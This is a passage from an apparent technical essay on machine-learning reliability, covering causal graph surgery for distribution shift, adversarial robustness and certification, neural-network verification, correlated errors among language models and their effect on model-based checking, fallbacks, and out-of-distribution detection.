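2. They add a square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between hospitals. The result is a selection diagram, and the variables that these nodes point to are called mutable. Here only aspirin is mutable, because prescribing habits vary.
3. They imagine an intervention, written do(A), that sets each patient's aspirin use to its actual value regardless of smoking. In the graph, this cuts every arrow into A, including the one from the square node.
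4. An algorithm checks whether the training data determine the resulting probability, and if so returns a formula for it.
5. The developers estimate each part of the formula with any machine-learning method they like.

For this graph the formula is

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A)

Neither factor depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin. Suppose 10% of patients have lung cancer and, among aspirin takers, chest pain affects 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. For an aspirin taker with chest pain, the product is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for cancer and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for no cancer. The estimated probability of cancer is therefore 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31, at every hospital.

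An ordinary model learns P(T|A,C) directly, and this probability depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin. Suppose a quarter of patients smoke, and that 25% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have lung cancer. If one hospital gives aspirin mostly to smokers, 20% of its aspirin takers might have cancer. Of every 100 aspirin takers, 16 would have chest pain, and 8 of those 16 would have cancer. A model trained there would estimate a 0.50 probability of lung cancer for an aspirin taker with chest pain.

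| Who gets aspirin | P(T given A) | True chance of cancer | Ordinary model from the first hospital | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly smokers (75% of aspirin takers) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Patients regardless of smoking | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Only non-smokers | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Of the three hospitals, the ordinary model is correct only at its own. The surgery estimate is the same at all three, but it is correct only where doctors prescribe aspirin regardless of smoking, because it is calculated under that assumption. At the first hospital, it is 19 percentage points too low. Stability means giving the same answer under every prescribing policy, which does not guarantee that the answer is accurate under each one.

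Surgery still does better than graph pruning, an earlier approach that removes features until the remaining ones predict equally well everywhere. Here pruning has to remove both features, because even the link between chest pain and cancer depends on who takes aspirin. With no features left, pruning gives every patient the same 10% chance of cancer.

### What graph surgery cannot do

Sometimes two causal models fit the graph and the training data equally well but predict different effects for the intervention. The effect is then not identifiable, and collecting more records of the same kind won't help. This would happen if aspirin itself affected the risk of lung cancer. Because smoking wasn't recorded, nobody could separate the effect of the drug from the effect of smoking, so P(T | do(A)) would be unknown.

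The algorithm then looks for another stable formula. With chest pain on record, it can use P(C|T,A) alone, which gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80. It uses the same formula if cancer is mutable, because P(T) is then no longer stable. This estimate is as stable as 0.31, but it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer and is far too high at all three hospitals. A clinic would do better to estimate its own cancer rate and correct for it. If the records also lacked chest pain, no stable formula would exist and the algorithm would return a failure. The developer would then at least know before release that these data cannot give a stable estimate.

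Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any estimator their algorithm returns is stable, and that it finds a stable surgery estimator whenever one exists. Both proofs assume that the graph is correct. If hospitals also differ in how they record chest pain, but the developers did not mark chest pain as mutable, the guarantees do not hold. The search is also slow because it tries every subset of the non-mutable features, and twenty such features have about a million subsets.

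The diagram, which Saria and Subbaswamy call an "invariance specification", is still useful because it makes part of the operating envelope explicit. A doctor who has never trained a model can look at it and object that chest pain should be mutable too.

### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues first simulated the aspirin case with continuous variables, varying how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. They compared surgery with ordinary regression on all features and with causal transfer learning, a pruning method that looks for features that predict equally well across several training environments. Surgery was the only method that was consistently stable over 50,000 simulated test environments. In 70% of runs, the pruning method kept all the features, which made it the same as ordinary regression.

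However, ordinary regression had the lowest error when the test environment was close to the training environments. The same was true in a second simulation, where the mechanism for cancer changed. Surgery does not use the link between aspirin and smoking, but that link is useful as long as prescribing habits stay the same.

The researchers knew the true graph in these simulations but had to guess it for their test on real data. The task was to predict hourly bike rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity. They assumed that the mechanisms behind humidity, temperature and wind change with the seasons. For each of two years, they trained the multi-environment methods on three seasons and tested on the fourth. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. Anchor regression is a method for shifts of limited size.

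| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
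| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases. It beat ordinary regression in three of the four cases from seasons 3 and 4, where regression had its largest errors of each year, and the researchers attribute this to surgery's stability. But surgery also had the highest error in two cases, including the worst result in the table, 54.8. Its average error over all eight cases was 34.7, slightly worse than ordinary regression's 33.9. That is disappointing for a method meant to avoid unexpectedly large errors, although a wrong guess about the graph could explain it.

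### Guarding against shifts of limited size

Surgery protects against any change in a mutable variable, however large. Other methods protect only against changes up to a chosen size ρ:

minimise over f the maximum of E_Q[loss(f)], over all distributions Q within distance ρ of the training data

Here f is the model and E_Q[loss(f)] is its average loss on data drawn from Q. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger ρ makes the model more conservative.

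In the aspirin example, a company might be confident that the share of aspirin takers with cancer stays between 0.10 and 0.20. The true chance for a patient with chest pain then lies between 0.31 and 0.50, so the bounded method's estimate of 0.40 is off by at most about 10 percentage points, while the surgery method could be off by 19. But at the hospital that gives aspirin only to non-smokers, the true chance is 0.17, so the bounded method would be off by 23 points and the surgery method by 13.

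Anchor regression needs a variable that nothing else in the graph influences, such as the season, and protects against shifts in that variable. It had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, in the five bike-rental cases that surgery did not win. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider its assumption reasonable for bike rentals, but object that someone has to choose beforehand how large a shift to protect against, and that the guarantee does not cover larger shifts. They chose twice the largest standard deviation of any variable in the training data. For safety-critical uses in unknown settings, they prefer protection against shifts of any size.

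The choice should depend on what the developers know about how much conditions can change. Weather has natural limits, and records from a hundred hospitals would show how widely prescribing varies. But a hospital can reverse a prescribing rule overnight, and measurements of past variation would not have included that change. If developers choose a limit, they should state it in the model's documentation so that buyers can check whether their own hospital falls within it.

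### Do causal features transfer better?

Much causal work rests on the simpler idea that a model should transfer better if it uses only the causes of the outcome, because other correlations are more likely to change. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on features that were almost certainly causes, on a wider set of "arguably causal" features, and on all available features. For diabetes, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causes, obesity as arguably causal because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure as an effect.

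The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both on data like the training data and in new domains. Their accuracy usually fell no further in the new domains, and in 7 of the 16 tasks it fell significantly less. Methods designed to learn causal or stable relationships did not improve on standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could run them.

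Some tasks had very few causal features, with only 5 of 40 for sepsis and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. The comparison is therefore partly between models with very little information and models with a lot. It also does not test graph surgery, which keeps effects such as chest pain if their mechanism is stable. When Nastl and Hardt added effects of the outcome to the causal features, accuracy in new domains rose in all five tasks that had such effects. This result fits the reasoning behind graph surgery better than it fits a rule of using only causes.

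Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationships to the outcome across domains, while many of the other features were stable. In predicting income, the unstable features included place of birth and race. Either these features were not proper causes or something unrecorded was influencing the result. In a simulation, the model with only the causal feature did better than the model with all the features when the effect of the non-causal features reversed after training, but worse when it did not.

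Reddy and colleagues also attribute these failures to unrecorded factors. In their simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls, because the environments differ in a hidden factor. Several methods designed to handle shifts between environments made the same mistake. Adding a feature related to the hidden factor helped, even though that feature did not cause the outcome. In the aspirin example, prescriptions for nicotine patches might partly substitute for the missing record of smoking.

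A later presentation of this work, *When Shifts Happen*, reports accuracy in new domains using Nastl and Hardt's feature groups. Boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, scored 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% when the arguably causal ones were added and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% with the same groups. Adding the arguably causal features improved accuracy for both models, while adding the rest made little difference.

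Both replies explain why the theory's assumptions failed on these data, but neither shows that a developer could have chosen better causal features beforehand, which a proactive method requires. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but want its supporters to produce realistic benchmarks on which it helps, which seems fair.

Whether a model benefits from ignoring an unstable feature depends on the size of the shift. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which shape determines the label but colour agrees with it in up to 98% of training cases. When the link with colour reversed, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model fell to about 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. But a model that used only colour would be right 98% of the time before the change, and the shape model would do better only if colour agreed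 with the label in fewer than 85% of cases. Many real shifts may be too small to reduce agreement that much.

A few labelled cases from the new setting can help decide which features a model should use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a skin cancer model applied to new patients with a different range of skin tones. The known causes of the disease are safe to use as features. One symptom may look different in the new patients, so there are two candidate models, one with the symptom and one without. The paper's method first rejects any candidate that is clearly worse than a model trained on the new cases alone, then uses those cases to choose among or combine the rest.

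For linear regression, they prove that this works if the best candidate's squared error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled cases. If the gap is smaller, no method can reliably gain from the candidates. A gap one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many cases to detect. Large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot.

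### Images, text and large pretrained models

A selection diagram needs named variables, such as the aspirin column in a hospital database. An X-ray consists of pixels, and nobody had listed the metal token as a feature before a network used it. Developers can still weaken an expected shortcut by choosing the training data. When Zech and colleagues gave both training hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, the identity of the hospital no longer predicted the disease, and the network scored nearly the same at those hospitals as at an outside one in Indiana. But a network trained on all the available images, including the shortcuts, scored higher in Indiana, 0.815 against 0.732. It had learned from several times as many images, and with so few Indiana cases the difference is uncertain. Still, discarding data to remove a shortcut may hurt performance more than it helps.

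Pretraining on a large, general dataset does not reliably remove shortcuts either. The pneumonia networks relied on them despite being pretrained on ImageNet. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reviews evidence that deep-learning models still commonly rely on cues such as image backgrounds, rare words and doctors' habits, which can make them unacceptably inaccurate for some groups even when their average accuracy is high.

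Methods that use data from the new setting do not always help. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), when only a few unlabelled images from the new setting were available, some of these methods did worse than ordinary training on image tests with misleading cues. Many such methods make the old and new images statistically similar, which can match the backgrounds instead of the objects. The paper's own method trains for the worst case over a range of plausible new settings. It improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds and 49.5% on photographs of celebrities, but only 6.6% on coloured digits.

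Language-model agents also remain sensitive to their surroundings. They scored much lower on tasks with added hazards. Developers can hardly draw a causal graph of everything in the training text, but they can list what is likely to change around the agent and keep that information out of the model. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that learned the old period from past cases will keep approving late refunds. An agent that looks up the rule for each request can adapt without retraining, if the document it finds is up to date.

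## Preventing errors in the model itself

A model can fail even when its training data are sound and conditions have not changed since training. Saria and Subbaswamy trace these errors to faulty assumptions and to fragility, where a tiny change to the input changes the answer. Engineers usually install a backup for a part that may fail despite every precaution, but a backup AI model is a much less effective safeguard than a backup pump.

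### Faulty assumptions

A model is misspecified if its form cannot represent the real relationship, whatever parameter values it learns in training. For example, sepsis can lower a patient's temperature as well as raise it. Suppose it affects 30% of patients at 35 °C, 5% at 37 °C and 30% at 39 °C. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of patients from each group would be flat, predicting a risk of about 22% at every temperature. That is too low for patients at 35 °C and 39 °C, and more than four times the actual rate at 37 °C. Adding more records in the same proportions would not correct these errors.

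Saria and Subbaswamy recommend choosing a form that suits what is already known about the problem, which here would be a U-shaped curve. The alternative is a nonparametric method, which does not fix the form in advance. It could make a separate estimate for each temperature range, but it would need more data because each estimate would depend mainly on the records in that range.

Developers also commonly assume that records are independent. This is wrong for geographic data and social networks, where the outcomes of neighbours or friends are linked, and for repeated records of one patient. Suppose a test set has 1,000 records, ten from each of 100 patients, and the model's errors on two records from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The records are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

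n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182

Here n is the number of records, m is the number per patient and ρ is the correlation. If the model is right on 90% of the records, the margin of error appears to be ±1.9 percentage points but is actually ±4.4.

Linked records, such as several from the same patient, can inflate a model's test score. If developers divide the records at random, most patients will have records in both the training set and the test set, so the model can score well by recognising individual patients. Dividing the data by patient, or by region for geographic data, prevents this.

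### Underspecification

Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the study found that they can behave very differently in use. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language, genomics and risk prediction from health records.

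Suppose every pneumonia patient in a hospital's data has both a clouded lung and a portable scan, and no other patient has either. One training run might produce a model that relies on the clouded lung, and another a model that relies on the type of scan. Both would get a perfect test score, and no case in the hospital's data would distinguish them. Underspecification is therefore a separate problem from distribution shift, although a shift often exposes it.

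In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models together, forcing them to compute different functions while restricting them to patterns found in real data. The models learned useful features that ordinary training had ignored, and a single model that combined these features did better in new settings. Teney and colleagues also concluded that, without further assumptions, accuracy in the original setting cannot show which model will do best elsewhere. Developers would therefore do well to keep several candidates and compare them on the harder conditions in the operating envelope, such as scans from another machine.

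### Fragile models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person.

Saria and Subbaswamy associate fragility with inputs made up of very many numbers. Small changes to each number can add up to a large change in the output. A typical image for an ImageNet model consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. Changing one number by 1/255, the smallest step in brightness, moves the total by about four millionths. Changing every number by one step, each in the direction that raises the total, raises it by 0.59, which could easily reverse a decision.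 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

To make a model less fragile, developers can replace the usual training objective with a robust one:

minimise over f the average, over training examples (x, y), of the maximum of loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ no larger than ε

Here δ is the change to an input and ε is the largest change allowed. The model f is trained on the worst version of each example instead of the original. In practice, developers use an attack program to search for that version and add what it finds to the training data. This method is called adversarial training.

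Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because the attack program may miss the worst change. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences that had seemed to work. Researchers therefore began to look for certificates of robustness, which are proofs that no change up to a stated size can alter a particular answer.

### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives such a certificate for any classifier, however large. Instead of classifying an image once, it classifies many copies with random noise added and returns the most common answer. The noise on each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For two classes, A and B, the argument goes as follows:

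1. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels A, with p above one half.
2. An attacker changes the image by a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d.
3. Of all classifiers that label a share p of the original copies A, the one that loses most of them has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The distance from the original image to this boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.
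4. After the attack, even this worst classifier labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the copies A.
5. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). R is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. If an attacker moves the image by 0.5, at least 61% of the copies will still get the label A. A change of 0.8 could lower the share to 38%, which would flip the answer.

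Developers can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure test. If 2,995 noisy copies all get the label A, p is above 0.999 with 95% confidence, and R is 1.55. Showing that p is above 0.9999 with the same confidence takes 29,956 copies, all labeled A, and raises R only to 1.86.

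Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering the stated radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one number in the image across its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 numbers by 8 steps each. A change spread evenly over the whole image must be less than one step per number. Sticking tape on a road sign or turning the camera slightly changes the image much more than this, so the certificate does not apply. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes the general point.

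### Certificates for larger models

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how quickly a model's output can change. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of K, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. If K = 2, a score of 3 therefore cannot fall to 0 unless the input moves by at least 1.5. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names this approach and randomised smoothing as the best available for changes measured by distance.

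A safe value for K is the product of the constants of all the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of 1,024, which leaves almost no radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building a network mainly from operations that preserve distances, as a rotation does, so the product stays at 1. Its largest versions have between one and two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at radius 1. Its certificates also hold with certainty, whereas smoothing leaves a small chance of error and needs thousands of runs per image.

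Language models are harder to certify because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), and adding a little normally distributed noise to a word has no clear meaning. Smoothing can still work if the input is numerical. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used two language models with eight billion parameters to recognise attacks from features of network traffic. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was between 14% and 57%, and in three of four cases it was no better than guessing. After training on noisy data, it rose to between 68% and 100%. However, the radius is tiny, and choosing among three or four types of traffic is a much narrower task than writing text.

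### Formal verification

A certificate from smoothing covers one input and the area around it. Formal verification can prove a statement about any exactly defined set of inputs, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. A verification tool proves that the statement holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

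Most leading tools work by passing ranges of values through the network. If an input x lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons both pass it on unchanged, the difference between their outputs is always 0. But a tool that tracks each neuron's range separately gives a range of −1 to 1 for that difference. Splitting the input range into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5 for each half. Further splitting narrows it more, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

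*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from the eight reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

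The size of network that a tool can handle depends on what the tool has to prove. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have 300 neurons and five inputs, so a tool can check broad statements about how they behave. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but the statements about it concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. For vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the organisers used versions with only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on small pictures.

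Verification tools can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six such networks. Each check had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 timed out. The table shows four of the networks. The allowed change applies to every pixel value in the image at once.

| Images and allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy | Timed out |
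|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network in the second row might be the more robust of the two at 2/255, since its proven accuracy would have been 74.6% if all its unresolved checks had succeeded. However, a buyer can rely only on the 60.3% that was actually proven.

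The tools themselves have bugs. The winner gave one verdict that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate gave 955. Vibecheck, which came second and whose developers had AI write much of the code, is not on the list of tools with such errors. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch mistakes, and eventually want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

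Nobody can verify a large language model for all prompts in this way. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Verification needs a set of inputs with enough structure to reason about as a whole.

One practical compromise is to verify a small filter placed in front of the language model. One set of problems in the competition uses filters that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate program turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the filter, a network with 128 hidden neurons, classifies them. The tools try to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its known paraphrases. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and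 the proof does not cover what the language model says afterwards.

### Redundancy and common causes

Since proofs cover so little, engineers would normally add redundancy. Suppose two models each err on 5% of cases, and a person decides the case whenever they disagree. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases.

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of cases, and 60% of each model's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as the same error in their training data. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures. They make both models fail on 0.6 × 5% = 3% of cases, and coincidence adds about 0.04 percentage points. The second model then catches about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 95% if their failures were independent.

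Adding more models does not prevent failures that have a common cause. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates around one in a billion. Seven models that each err 5% of the time would meet that standard if their errors were independent, because the chance of all seven erring at once would be 0.05⁷, which is below one in a billion. But if a common cause makes every model fail on the same 3% of cases, all seven will still fail together on those cases.

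Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two models that each fail 5% of the time, this is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%. A correlation of 0.25 raises the joint failure rate to 1.4%, nearly six times the rate for independent failures. The 3% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

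### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

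*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more recent measurements with similar results. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for linked records, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were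 right only 91% of the time.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. No vote or selection among the answers can be right when every model is wrong, so neither method could achieve more than 94.8% accuracy on these problems. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and Chen puts the true rate at between 1.7 and 3.4 times the prediction.

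Some of the overlap may come from the tests. A wrong answer key makes every good model appear to fail on the same question. People also disagree on many of Kohli's items, and the "correct" answer is whatever most of 100 people chose. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong at once, and the human figures come from other questions. Correcting for these problems could lower the figures, but it seems unlikely that the models' errors would turn out to be anywhere near independent.

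### Using one model to check another

Many companies use one language model to check another's work, but this check misses errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

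Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. They also used a simple classifier to read the models' internal activity instead of asking for an answer. This reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate than the answers. The errors in these readings were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

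Choosing a checker from a different company, as is commonly advised, helped very little. With one type of internal reading, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for models from different families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn much more by testing its own pair on its own cases than by looking at who made the models.

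A team can detect some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and, in 6 of those, both also accept the true claim. The test proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other 4 pairs, where at least one model rejects the true claim and so gives consistent but wrong answers. A model trained to be consistent could therefore pass this test and still share many errors with another model.

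A second model can still be useful. In the same experiments, disagreement between two internal readings exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate one's errors. But Pan and colleagues point out that a checking stage that adds no new information only reprocesses the evidence it receives. Running code against tests adds new information, and so does looking up a customer's booking before a refund, but a second model that reads the same text and gives its opinion adds much less.

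Choosing the right model for each question is also hard. In Chen's smaller comparison of 15 models, the best one was right on 92.3% of a mixed set of questions, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7%. None of the four selectors Chen tried closed a meaningful part of this gap. One, a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

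### Falling back to something simpler

If a second model is likely to share the first one's errors, the backup should work differently from the first model. Thomas Dietterich, who served on the same National Academies committee as Pappas, tells Frueh that systems should detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable strategy. A self-driving car that is unsure what it sees could slow down and take more pictures. The fallback may also be a fixed rule or a network small enough to verify, even if it performs less well.

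How much a fallback helps depends on which cases reach it. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the system passes 100 of the cases to a person, who gets 5 wrong. If those 100 cases include 32 of the model's errors, 18 remain, and the total falls to 23. If the system picks the 100 at random, they will include only about 5 of the model's errors, and the person will add 5, so the total stays at about 50. The person's error rate also has to be measured on cases like the ones they will receive, which are probably harder than average. If the person gets 20 wrong instead of 5 in the first example, the total is 38.

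A fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If fog obscures a camera's view, a radar might serve as a backup, but a simpler program that reads the same camera would not. People who serve as the fallback need enough time and practice to take over. A hospital ward that has relied on sepsis alerts for years may no longer do the routine checks that the alerts replaced. It also matters whether the system can stop safely, since a car in the fast lane cannot simply switch itself off the way a lender can delay a loan application.

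For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses as the risk rises, from extra logging, to pausing and asking a person, to blocking the action or isolating the system. A company should not penalise an agent for a justified handover as it would for a wrong action. An agent that cannot confirm a refund could prepare the payment and leave it for an employee to approve. This fallback does not work if the employee approves every payment without looking.

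## Spotting unreliable individual outputs

A fallback is only useful if the system sends it the right cases, so the system has to assess the reliability of each output as it appears, before anyone knows the correct answer. Saria and Subbaswamy use the term "point-wise reliability" for how far a user can trust one particular output, whatever the model's average accuracy.

### Density and local fit

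Saria and Subbaswamy use two criteria to spot unreliable individual outputs. The density criterion is whether the new case resembles the training data, and the local fit criterion is whether the model was accurate on the training cases most like the new one.

A case can pass the density test and fail the local fit test, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital trained its sepsis model only on adults, and a six-year-old arrives. No training record is close, so the child fails on density. The nearest records belong to small young adults, on whom the model was nearly always right, so the child passes on local fit, although accuracy on those adults is weak evidence of accuracy on children. A 70-year-old on chemotherapy might resemble 200 training patients and so pass on density, but fail on local fit if the model was wrong about 60 of them.

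*Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy, 2024) describes both situations in weather forecasts for 11 Australian sites. The model, a set of decision trees, learned from the previous nine weeks of data. On 30 March 2023 the dew point at Archerfield Airport fell below every value in those nine weeks. Decision trees cannot extrapolate, so the forecast was much too high. At the same airport, one common combination of wind and time of day made up 13.5% of the training data but 18.2% of the error.

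Their system flags a forecast if its most important input is outside the training range, if it belongs to a group with at least twice the usual error, or if the model did badly on the three nearest training cases. Together these checks flagged 5–10% of forecasts, whose typical error was 1.1 to 1.5 times the site's average. That difference is modest, and the nearest-case check alone was weaker still. At some sites, the forecasts it flagged seem to have been better than average. One flagged temperature forecast was closer to the truth than the standard forecast that a customer would have used instead. Before acting on such flags, a user needs to know that the standard forecast does better on the flagged cases.

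### Out-of-distribution detection

The density criterion is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that come from a different process than the ordinary data, such as an X-ray of a hand sent to a pneumonia model.

The simplest detector checks whether each feature lies within its training range, so it misses impossible combinations of values. If the records cover ages from 2 to 90 and weights from 10 to 120 kg, a three-year-old weighing 90 kg passes both checks. Other detectors estimate how densely the training records fill the area around the new case, so they would flag this child.

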